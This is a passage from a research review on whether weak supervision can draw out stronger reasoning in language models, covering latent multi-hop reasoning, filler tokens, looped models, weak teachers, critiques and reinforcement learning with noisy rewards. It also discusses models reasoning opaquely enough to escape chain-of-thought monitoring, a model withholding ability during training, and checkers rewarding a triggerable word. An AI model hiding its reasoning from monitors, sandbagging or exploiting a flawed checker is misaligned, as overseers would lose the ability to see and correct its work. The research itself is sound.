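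Researchers have struggled to tell whether models combine facts in this way, because a model may have seen the combination in its training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. Knowledge added by fine-tuning may therefore be harder to use in a single pass than knowledge from pretraining.

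In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested LLMs on questions that combine real facts in ways unlikely to appear in any text, such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year equal to 1900 plus an element's atomic number. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Some prompts included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
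|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored at most 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

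Another of Greenblatt's comparisons shows how much accuracy can fall when a task adds one more dependent step. Models first had to recall and add two numbers, such as the age at which someone died and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of these sums right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 86%. When models had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, accuracy fell to 36% for Gemini and 7% for Opus, although looking up an element by its number is easy on its own. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

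Depth is only part of the explanation. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. The model can therefore do at least four dependent lookups in a single pass if it can read the facts from the prompt. Recalling them from memory probably uses more layers or fails more often. How well known the facts are also matters, at least for some models. On more prominent facts, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, though Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

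#### Filler and repeated questions

Filler contains no information about the question, but each filler token adds another position at which the model can compute before it answers. In Greenblatt's earlier tests on about 900 mostly easy competition problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Counting, rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about equally well, and it made little difference whether the prompt described the filler as helpful or distracting, so the benefit seems to come from the extra positions themselves.

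Repeating the question worked about as well as adding filler. A model reads from left to right, so when it first reaches "What element has atomic number", it has not yet seen the rest of the question. When it reads the second copy, it can use the whole of the first copy at every word.

He and colleagues point out that filler lets a model run more steps in parallel but doesn't extend the longest possible sequence of dependent steps, because every position has the same number of layers. This fits the gains in arithmetic, where much of the work can run in parallel, but it doesn't easily explain the near-doubling of Gemini's score on three-hop questions. The extra positions may give the model several attempts at recalling each fact, but nobody has established this.

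A few hundred meaningless tokens can thus raise a model's score without any training. An experiment that adds these tokens for the student but not for the ceiling model would overstate how much the labels drew out.

### Longer problems in newer models

The amount a model can do without writing out its reasoning has grown quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by taking the hardest problems a model can solve and estimating how long they would take a strong competition student. In the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes without writing any steps, up from about 6 minutes at most for earlier models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports these figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) and notes that both are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

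Much of this ability seems to come from pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) finds that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base models have lower perplexity, meaning the base models predict text more accurately. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects further evidence of this correlation. If the relationship is causal, pretraining largely determines what a model can do in one pass, before weak supervision begins.

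Architecture also matters, as Wang and colleagues find. According to a press report that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times before producing a token. Part of the jump from 6 to 40 minutes may therefore come from extra depth. The theoretical limit still applies when the number of loops is fixed, because the depth is then fixed too. If the number of loops grows with the problem, the loops can replace written steps.

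A looped model can have a large opaque serial depth with few layers, so the number of layers is a poor guide to its depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes how to calculate this measure, which is the length of the longest path of computation that does not pass through something people can interpret, such as written reasoning.

### Reasoning in hidden states

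A model can also gain depth by feeding its activations back into itself. In ordinary generation, each forward pass ends with a token, which becomes part of the next input. Latent reasoning skips the token and uses the activations from the end of one pass as an input to the next. The model returns to generating tokens only for its answer.

Nobody can write the correct activations for such a step, so training has to supervise them indirectly. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, compare four methods. The supervision they call weak is incomplete but contains no wrong labels:

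- **Coconut** gradually replaces written steps with latent ones and trains the model only on the text that remains.
- **CODI** trains the model on the final text and also makes its last latent state resemble that of a teacher that has just finished reasoning in writing.
- **SIM-CoT** requires each latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the corresponding written step.
- **CoLaR** makes each latent state match the average representation of several written tokens, five in these experiments.

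The researchers count Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised, and SIM-CoT and CoLaR as strongly supervised. To test whether the models used their latent steps, they added overwhelming random noise to the latent state just before the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.2 1B on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on ProsQA, logic puzzles with two possible answers.

| Method | Supervision | GSM8K | GSM8K with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
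|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Written chain of thought | | 61.7 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

Coconut and CODI kept about half of their accuracy in mathematics when the noise made the latent state useless, so they must have found many of the answers by a shortcut from the question. On the logic puzzles, every method except CoLaR relied almost entirely on shortcuts. Results were similar when the latent steps were removed altogether, with CODI still solving about 30% of the mathematics problems.

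The written chain of thought scored 0.4% on questions with two possible answers, which is far below guessing. This suggests that the noise stopped the model from giving a usable answer, which makes the comparison less informative than it looks.

Supervising the latent steps more closely reduced the shortcuts but had drawbacks. CoLaR depended most on its latent steps and was the least accurate method in mathematics. It also retained fewer possible answers. Across 100 final answers sampled per problem from GPT-2 models, an improved version of Coconut gave about 16 different answers on average, and CoLaR gave about 3.

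The improved Coconut model's latent states often kept the right answer possible without making it the most likely one. The model gave the right answer at least once in 100 samples on 69% of problems, but its most common answer was right on only 39%. With the same number of written steps instead of latent ones, both figures were about 44%. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B are tiny by current standards, and larger models may use latent steps differently.

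### A high score under a low ceiling

When an experiment requires immediate answers, its ceiling reflects only what the strong model can do in one pass, which can be far below what it could do if it wrote out its reasoning first. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 55%, the student 64% and the ceiling model 65%, all answering immediately. PGR is (64 − 55) / (65 − 55) = 0.9. If the strong model would score 90% with written reasoning, the student has closed only (64 − 55) / (90 − 55) = 0.26 of the gap between the weak supervisor and that score.

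Real gaps can be this large. Opus 4.5 scored 45% on the competition problems when it answered immediately and 91% when it could reason at length. In experiments by He and colleagues, larger models solved more of MATH-500 in one pass, but the share of problems that needed the chain of thought stayed roughly the same. A larger student may therefore be able to solve more problems in one pass without reducing what the experiment misses.

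It also matters whether the supervisor can reason in writing, because a weak model that does so could outscore a strong model that has to answer at once. The usual formula for PGR would then have a negative denominator, even though the supervisor would still be the less capable model if both could write.

A low score after training can mean that the model lacks the skill, that it has the skill but the training did not steer it there, or that it has the skill only when it can write. Two further tests help to tell these apart:

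| Reason for failure | Score with correct labels and an immediate answer | Score with correct labels and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | Low | Low |
| The training did not steer the model to the skill | High | High |
| The model needs to write to use the skill | Low | High |

Correct labels sharply raised Llama 3.1 70B's low zero-shot accuracy on TruthfulQA without any written reasoning, so the low accuracy was due to poor steering. Better labels, or a method such as Internal Coherence Maximization, can fix this kind of failure.

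Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. Without writing out its reasoning, the model was wrong in all 128 attempts. It almost certainly knows each fact, and could add 76 and 6 and answer "lead" if it could write the steps down. More labels that give only the final answer are unlikely to help much, because the difficulty is fitting the steps into one pass.

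A model can also fail for more than one reason at once. Solved examples helped Llama 2 70B with school mathematics mainly by steering it towards writing out solutions, which let it use the arithmetic it already knew. The tests in the table can mislead, because a large set of correct labels may teach the model a skill it lacked, and its earlier failure would then look like poor steering.

If a model needs to write out its reasoning to do a task, the developer has to either supervise that reasoning, for example by training the model on a weaker model's worked solutions, or reward the answer the model gives after reasoning. Training the model with yes/no labels on immediate answers does neither, because the model writes no reasoning before those answers.

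### Judging a written solution

Some tasks suit immediate answers because the prompt already contains the reasoning. When Wen and colleagues tested Internal Coherence Maximization on school mathematics, each prompt gave a problem and a complete solution, and the model only had to label the solution true or false. In one solution, Arnel shares 5 × 8 = 40 pencils with his friends and keeps 10, so his ten boxes held 50 pencils, or 5 each.

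To solve this problem, a model has to find 40 before it can find 50, and 50 before it can find 5. To judge the solution, it can check all three calculations at once, because the numbers they use are already in the prompt. It then needs one more step to combine the results, and the solution fails if any check fails. The model also has to compare the calculations with the question, since the arithmetic can be correct but not answer the question, though it can do much of this in parallel too.

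The advantage of checking over solving grows with the length of the solution. If each multiplication takes two rounds, a calculation with 50 nested multiplications takes 100 rounds to solve. Checking a full written solution takes about four: two to redo all the multiplications in parallel, one to compare the results with those in the text and one to combine the verdicts. We therefore can't use a model's accuracy at judging solutions to estimate how often it could produce the answers itself without writing out its reasoning. The same applies to results from the probes and prompts that Canavan and colleagues tested on these problems.

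He and colleagues show that this kind of checking works when each step follows from the question and a limited number of earlier steps by a computation short enough for one pass. A textbook proof that spells everything out may meet this condition. But a research proof may replace two pages of argument with the phrase "follows by a standard argument", and a grader that answers immediately would have to reconstruct those pages in a single pass.

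If the solution gives only a final answer, a one-pass grader generally has no advantage over a one-pass solver. When there are few possible answers, a solver could run the grader on all of them in parallel and pick the one that passes. But some answers are easy to check without any working. For example, finding the factors of 391 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that they are 17 and 23.

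## Can a weaker model's worked solutions or critiques draw out stronger reasoning?

A student that trains on a supervisor's worked solutions can learn the habit of working in steps, but it can also copy the supervisor's mistakes. The habit should be easier to learn because it appears in every solution, while a particular arithmetic error may appear only once.

Training on answers alone can even harm a student that already reasons in writing. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) finds that ordinary fine-tuning on examples without written reasoning can make reasoning models stop writing out their reasoning.

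### One problem, three kinds of supervision

An example from *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* shows how much more a solution can convey. The task is to count the sequences of one to ten sets in which each set contains only whole numbers from 1 to 10 and includes everything in the set before it, then give the last digit of the total.

In a sequence of n sets, each number can first appear in any of the n sets or not at all, which gives it n + 1 options. With ten numbers, there are (n + 1)^10 sequences of that length. The total is 2^10 + 3^10 + … + 11^10, which ends in 5.

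The untrained student gave every number three options, regardless of the sequence's length, and answered 9. The weak teacher found the right sum but wrote that 5^10 ends in 0, so it answered 0. The table compares three ways this teacher could supervise the student. The critique is invented.

| Supervision | What the student receives | What it can learn from this |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "0" | A wrong answer, and nothing about the method |
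| Worked solution | The n + 1 options, the sum, ten last digits (one of them wrong) and "0" | The method, most of the calculation and one false fact |
| Critique of the student's attempt | "The number of options should depend on the length of the sequence" | Where its own method fails, but no method or answer to copy |

After training on this teacher's solutions, the student worked through the problem in the same orderly way but without the mistake, and reached the correct answer.

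### Early results with weak solutions

Training a strong model on a weaker model's solutions worked poorly in the 2024 paper *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, which used three small models to supervise Llama 2 70B in mathematics. Each small model trained on correct solutions to half of the problems, then wrote its own solutions to the other half. After training on all of Gemma 2B's solutions, Llama scored 10.0% on the competition problems in MATH, below Gemma's own 11.6%. On the easier GSM8K, Llama scored 29.0%, compared with Gemma's 25.2%.

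With four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt and no training, the student scored 56.5% on GSM8K, about twice its accuracy after training on thousands of flawed solutions.

The researchers therefore developed a method with two stages. The first selects solutions that are probably right:

1. The weak model solves each problem. The strong model also solves it, with four weak solutions in its prompt.
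2. The researchers keep the problems on which both models reach the same answer, and fine-tune the strong model on both sets of solutions. On GSM8K, they do this twice.

The second stage uses the weak model's mistakes:

3. The trained student solves each problem ten times. If at least six attempts reach the same answer, the researchers treat it as correct.
4. They pair a solution that reaches this answer with one that does not, and train the student to prefer the first. One solution in each pair comes from the weak model.

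In one problem, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has 10. The weak model overlooked "twice" and answered 10 + 5 = 15. The student's own attempts gave 2 × 10 + 5 = 25. Training on this pair teaches the student to avoid the weak model's mistake.

The table gives accuracy in percent. For GSM8K and MATH, the last column shows the better of two ways of training on the pairs.

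| Test | Supervisor | Supervisor's score | All weak solutions | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 25.2 | 29.0 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| MATH | Gemma 2B | 11.6 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| OlympicArena | Llama 3 8B | 11.8 | 12.5 | 11.8 | 15.7 |

Selection worked much better on the easier problems. With Gemma as supervisor, about 88% of the selected answers were right on GSM8K, but only about 31% on MATH. The models agreed so rarely on MATH that the researchers had to add unselected solutions. One of the two ways of training on pairs lowered the MATH score to 11.6%. The other produced students that did better on the hardest MATH problems than a student trained on correct solutions.

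After stage 1, the student did no better on GSM8K than the untrained student with four examples in its prompt, although another version of this stage reached 60.1%. With better examples, prompting alone reached 64.1%, close to the full method. Good examples are difficult to find without correct answers, but these results suggest that much of the training only recovered what a prompt could already bring out.

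The weak model's mistakes did help in the second stage. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, training on pairs of solutions raised accuracy from 62.6% to 66.2%. When both solutions in each pair came from the student instead, accuracy was 62.4%.

The researchers chose OlympicArena, a set of olympiad-level questions, to get closer to the case where nobody knows the answers. They also wanted a harder test because prompting already drew out most of what the student, Llama 3 70B, could do on GSM8K and MATH, where further training helped little or did harm. On OlympicArena, the student had 6,020 training questions without solutions. The method's advantage over plain training was ten of the 313 test questions, so some of it may be chance.

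### Weak teachers that have learned to reason

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* got better results a year later with a different kind of teacher, Qwen2.5 models that had already gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each teacher wrote one solution to every problem in the harder part of the MATH training set. The researchers then fine-tuned a larger Qwen2.5 model on either all the solutions or only those with the correct final answer.

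The table gives accuracy on MATH in percent. The last column is for the same student trained directly with reinforcement learning.

| Teacher → student | Teacher | Untrained student | All solutions | Correct only | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B → 7B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| 1.5B → 7B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| 1.5B → 14B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
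| 7B → 14B | 77.8 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| 14B → 32B | 80.6 | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 82.2 |

The main result, from the second row, is that weak supervision can recover about 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning ((79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 0.94). This figure applies to one pair of models on one test, and it depends on using correct answers to filter the solutions. Without the filter, recovery is 0.58. In the first row, recovery without the filter is 0.41 even though training lowered the student's score by 8 points, so this measure, like PGR, can hide harm.

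The teachers were smaller than their students but not always worse at the task. The 7B and 14B teachers scored far above the students they taught. The 1.5B teacher scored about the same as its 7B student did before training, averaging 30.9% across all five tests to the student's 30.7%. The 1.5B teacher and its 14B student are a clearer case of a weaker model improving a stronger one. The teacher's correct solutions raised the student's average from 35.9% to 47.1%, compared with 54.7% for reinforcement learning.

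Fine-tuning the 7B student on the 1.5B teacher's correct solutions took one twenty-fifth of the training time that reinforcement learning did, and the student's average score was about 3% higher in relative terms. The teacher still needed reinforcement learning, but it is a much smaller model.

#### Size, accuracy and reasoning ability

Students learned about as much from a 1.5B teacher as from a 32B one when neither teacher had gone through reinforcement learning. Among teachers trained with reinforcement learning, size helped only up to a point. Replacing a 1.5B teacher with a 7B one raised the 32B student's MATH score by 11.4%, but going from a 7B teacher to a 32B one added only 0.4%.

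A teacher's accuracy was also a poor guide to how well its student would do. On AMC, a set of 40 American competition problems, the 32B teacher trained without reinforcement learning scored 42.5%, and the 1.5B teacher trained with it scored 27.5%. But the 7B student scored 52.5% after learning from the 1.5B teacher and 40.0% after learning from the 32B teacher, which was no better than before training.

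The researchers conclude that a teacher's reasoning ability matters more than its size or accuracy. But a "reasoner" in this study is a model trained with reinforcement learning. That training may have changed more than how well the model organizes its steps, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

A weak teacher that reasons well does not suit every student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared many pairs of models and found no simple rule based on size or model family for matching teachers to students. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, could be an ineffective teacher for a 14B student. Some of the largest teachers often did worse than a 32B teacher.

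### How many errors can a student tolerate?

Students improved even when every solution they trained on had a wrong final answer. The 7B student's average rose from 30.7% to 43.8% when it trained only on the 1.5B teacher's wrong solutions, compared with 50.8% when it trained only on the teacher's correct ones.

Removing wrong solutions can even lower accuracy. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, while one trained on only the 421 correct solutions scored 43.3%. The filter had mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. The difference is only two of the AIME's 30 problems, but the gap on another competition was 20 points.

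In *Shape of Thought* (2025), Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues examined a small sample of solutions by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Six of ten solutions with wrong answers had only minor problems, and four of ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed.

To find out how much bad reasoning a student could tolerate, Chandra and colleagues had the same model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer and trained Gemma 2 2B on the result:

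| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The untrained student scored 12%, so training only on thoroughly flawed solutions made it worse. The teacher here was the stronger model, but the result suggests that a student can learn from a weak teacher's solutions only if their reasoning makes sense, even if they contain slips.

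### Critiques of the student's own attempts

A supervisor who cannot solve a problem may still notice that an attempt ignores a condition or skips a case. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues tested whether pointing out such errors helps a stronger model. They first tried this without training: the strong model answered, the weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it.

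| Test | Critic → strong model | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Phi-4-mini 3.8B → Phi-4 14B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4-mini 3.8B → Phi-4 14B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

Only the improvement on IFEval is large. The others amount to about three of 198 science questions and two of 60 competition problems.

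Some of the IFEval gain may come simply from having a second try. Jin and colleagues also gave the model 16 attempts at each task, and at least one was right on 77.8% of tasks without critiques and 90.8% with them. When they instead reused a critique that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such a critique existed, the figure was still 88.0%. On GPQA, reusing harmful critiques eliminated the gain. But 16 attempts are a poor test there, because 16 random guesses among four options would almost always include the right one.

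Bad critiques may harm stronger models more than weaker ones. *Opera* (2026), which studies critics for coding agents, finds that feedback helps stronger models solve more of the tasks they had failed, but also more often causes them to fail tasks they would otherwise have solved.

#### Training on the critiques

Jin and colleagues then tried to make the improvement last when no critic is present:

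1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model critiques each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer with the critique in its prompt.
4. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful.
5. The strong model goes through its original answer word by word, predicting each next word both with and without the critique in its prompt. Training moves the predictions made without the critique towards those made with it.
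6. The updated model writes new answers, and the process starts again, so new critiques address the mistakes it still makes.

In the problem about sets, suppose the model has written "each number has". It gives "three" an 80% probability of being the next word without the critique, but only 20% with it. Training lowers the 80% towards 20%, so the model becomes less likely to make this mistake without the critique.

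On IFEval, Phi-4 14B improved from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%, averaged over eight answers to each question. On science questions from GPQA, with Qwen3-1.7B supervising Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell back to 39.3% after ten. The test had only 121 questions, so chance may explain part of these changes.

The critic does not need the correct answer, but the filter in step 4 does. The method as tested therefore suits problems that are too hard for the critic but whose answers someone can check. For such problems, a developer could also reward the student directly through reinforcement learning.

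### Does this training only teach a format?

If wrong solutions help nearly as much as right ones, the student may only be learning how to present its answers. This probably explains part of the improvement. Before training, the 7B student in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* scored 14% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

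In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), Yu, Liang and colleagues provide more evidence that the content of the solutions matters little. They trained several models on solutions by Qwen3-4B. In mathematics, wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement that correct ones did. They also tested one model on the problems it had seen wrong solutions to, and its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%. If it had memorized the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen.

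They also trained 8B and 14B models only on problems the models could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. This training helped about as much as training on randomly chosen problems. The models can't have gained much from the answers themselves, since they mostly knew them already.

But working in steps affects more than how a solution is presented. Li, Cao and colleagues (*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, 2025) damaged a reasoning model's solutions in various ways, then trained a 32-billion-parameter student on them. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

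| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two-thirds of steps deleted | 53.5% |

The student trained on solutions with missing steps picked up the style of reasoning, using words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before, but was less accurate. To improve, students needed examples in which each step followed from the ones before.

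Whether the solutions are correct also matters more on some tasks than on others. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and a single wrong operation ruins the result. Chandra and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B reached 36% with correct solutions and only 16% with wrong ones.

These results fit elicitation better than teaching or formatting alone. The student learns to apply what it knows over many steps, and the supervisor can know less than the student. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) takes a similar view of reasoning models in general. It tests this view by steering a base model's activations towards particular reasoning behaviours, at moments chosen by a classifier derived from a reasoning model.

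How much reasoning is left to draw out depends on whether the student already reasons at length. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu et al., 2026) used Qwen3-8B as the student, with its mode for reasoning before answering switched off. The student averaged 17.0% on four competition tests. Fine-tuning it on solutions from a 4B model trained with reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7%, just below the 4B model's own 48.8%.

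The student overtook the smaller model when it learned only what reinforcement learning had changed. *Allspark* (2026) notes that several recent methods work this way. For each possible next word, the training target was

target score = student's original score + α × (4B model's score after reinforcement learning − its score before)

The weight α sets the size of the adjustment. The subtraction removes much of the small model's behavior from before reinforcement learning, including its limitations. The student reached 51.8%.

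This is a large improvement, but most of the ability was available without this training. Qwen3-8B scored 68.9% on the 2024 AIME and 60.1% on the 2025 AIME after the training, while Jin and colleagues measured 71.7% on the two combined by leaving the student's reasoning mode on. When they added a weaker model's critiques, the student solved only two more of the 60 problems.

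## When does reinforcement learning work with few, noisy or self-made rewards?

A student model that trains on worked solutions can imitate them. In reinforcement learning, it gets only a checker's scores for its own attempts, and these scores can only strengthen what it already does at least occasionally.

### What a model learns from 16 attempts

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the results below, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another:

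advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one:

| Right answers | Average reward | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
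|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 16 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 of 16 | 1 | 0 | – |

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A single success in a group of 16 attempts is reinforced nearly four times as strongly as each success when there are eight. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that groups with identical rewards are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average will have no success in about 85% of groups of 16 (0.99^16 ≈ 0.85). A model that withholds its ability in every attempt would also learn nothing from the problem.

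### How poor can the rewards be?

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) tested three kinds of weak supervision: few examples, wrong labels, and rewards that the model generates itself. The experiments used general-purpose Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion, some of which had extra pretraining on about a trillion tokens of mathematics. The problems came from mathematics, science, and graph puzzles that rarely appear in pretraining data, such as finding the largest island on a grid.

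For each model, the researchers kept only problems that it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. The smaller models never solved a graph puzzle, so only the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters could train on those puzzles. Selecting problems this way requires knowing the correct answers. A supervisor without them might choose many problems that teach the model nothing, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

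#### Eight examples

A model that practises the same eight problems at every step soon earns nearly full reward on them. Rahman and colleagues call the reward saturated when it first reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. The table shows when the reward saturated and how many percentage points the model had gained by then on a test in the same domain: MATH-500 for mathematics, a set of hard questions for science, and the island puzzle for graphs.

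| Training problems | Model | Saturation step | Gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 or 42.6 (the paper gives both) |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.2 3B | 55 | 10.8 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 |
| Science | Llama 3.2 3B | 61 | 1.8 |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 19.8 |
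| Graph puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 1.8 |

For Qwen models in mathematics, training on eight problems worked about as well as training on thousands. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached saturation on eight problems at step 302. At that point, a copy training on 2,048 problems scored 1.1 points lower on average. Further training on the eight problems added at most 1.5 points on MATH-500. Llama needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully on new problems.

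Llama's quick success on the training problems was a bad sign. A model can earn reward on eight problems by memorising the answers instead of getting better at reasoning, and memorising them doesn't help on other problems. Llama 3.2 3B was earning nearly all the available reward in mathematics after 55 steps, but its test scores had risen much less than Qwen's and did not improve with more training. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was mostly memorising.

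The saturation step does not precisely predict the size of the gain. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated well before its maths-specialised version but gained more on MATH-500. On another graph puzzle, Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.1 points by step 29, more than the 8.3 points Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained by step 150. Saturation is more useful as a warning, because longer training is unlikely to help if the reward has levelled off and test scores are flat.

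#### Wrong labels

For each label they corrupted, Rahman and colleagues sampled 96 attempts from the model and put its most common wrong answer in the answer key. Training easily reinforces these errors because the model already tends to give the answer that now earns the reward.

When up to 30% of the training labels were wrong, most test scores stayed close to those from training on correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong labels, but they did worse on graph puzzles once half the labels were wrong. Llama did worse on mathematics and science at that same level. In mathematics, Llama earned almost the same training reward regardless of how many labels were wrong, so it was learning wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

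Wrong labels can harm reinforcement learning even when it tolerates them. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a dataset of supposedly wrong answers from an earlier study and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the automatic checker had missed some correct answers because they were in a different format. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the remaining wrong answers as labels. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, and no higher than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over several tests, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

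These results are compatible with Rahman and colleagues' findings, since a model can improve on its starting score and still score well below a model trained on correct labels. Rahman and colleagues also used an automatic checker to identify wrong answers, so some of their corrupted labels may have been correct too.

Random errors by the checker are easier to tolerate. For these, Gupta and Joshi describe a simple measure of how much useful signal remains:

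signal = 1 − share of wrong attempts rewarded − share of right attempts rejected

If a checker rewards 70% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones, the signal is the difference, 0.5, and the model should learn at roughly half the usual speed. When the signal is zero, rewards carry no information about correctness, and when it is negative, wrong answers are rewarded more often than right ones. In one cited study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the signal was still 0.4, so the formula leaves out something about the model.

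Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. When a checker also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy on an arithmetic task ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

#### Rewards the model makes itself

If nobody can check the answers, the reward can come from the model's own outputs. Rahman and colleagues tested two such proxy rewards. Self-certainty rewards an attempt more when the model was more confident about each next word. Majority voting treats the most common answer among 16 attempts as correct and rewards the attempts that match it.

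Training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting brought lasting gains only for the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 regardless of the question, and because all its attempts agreed, each earned the full reward. In one attempt, it correctly calculated that a solution required 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer.

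He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why such rewards can help at first and then fail. In their analysis of majority voting, fully optimising for the current vote changes the share of attempts that give the majority answer as follows:

new share = m × share / (m × share + 1 − share)

Here m is a number above 1 that depends on the training settings. If m is 3 and 40% of attempts give the majority answer, the share rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95% with successive updates. Real updates move the share in the same direction, but less far. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is correct. If it is, a model that was right 40% of the time becomes right nearly every time; otherwise, the model becomes reliably wrong.

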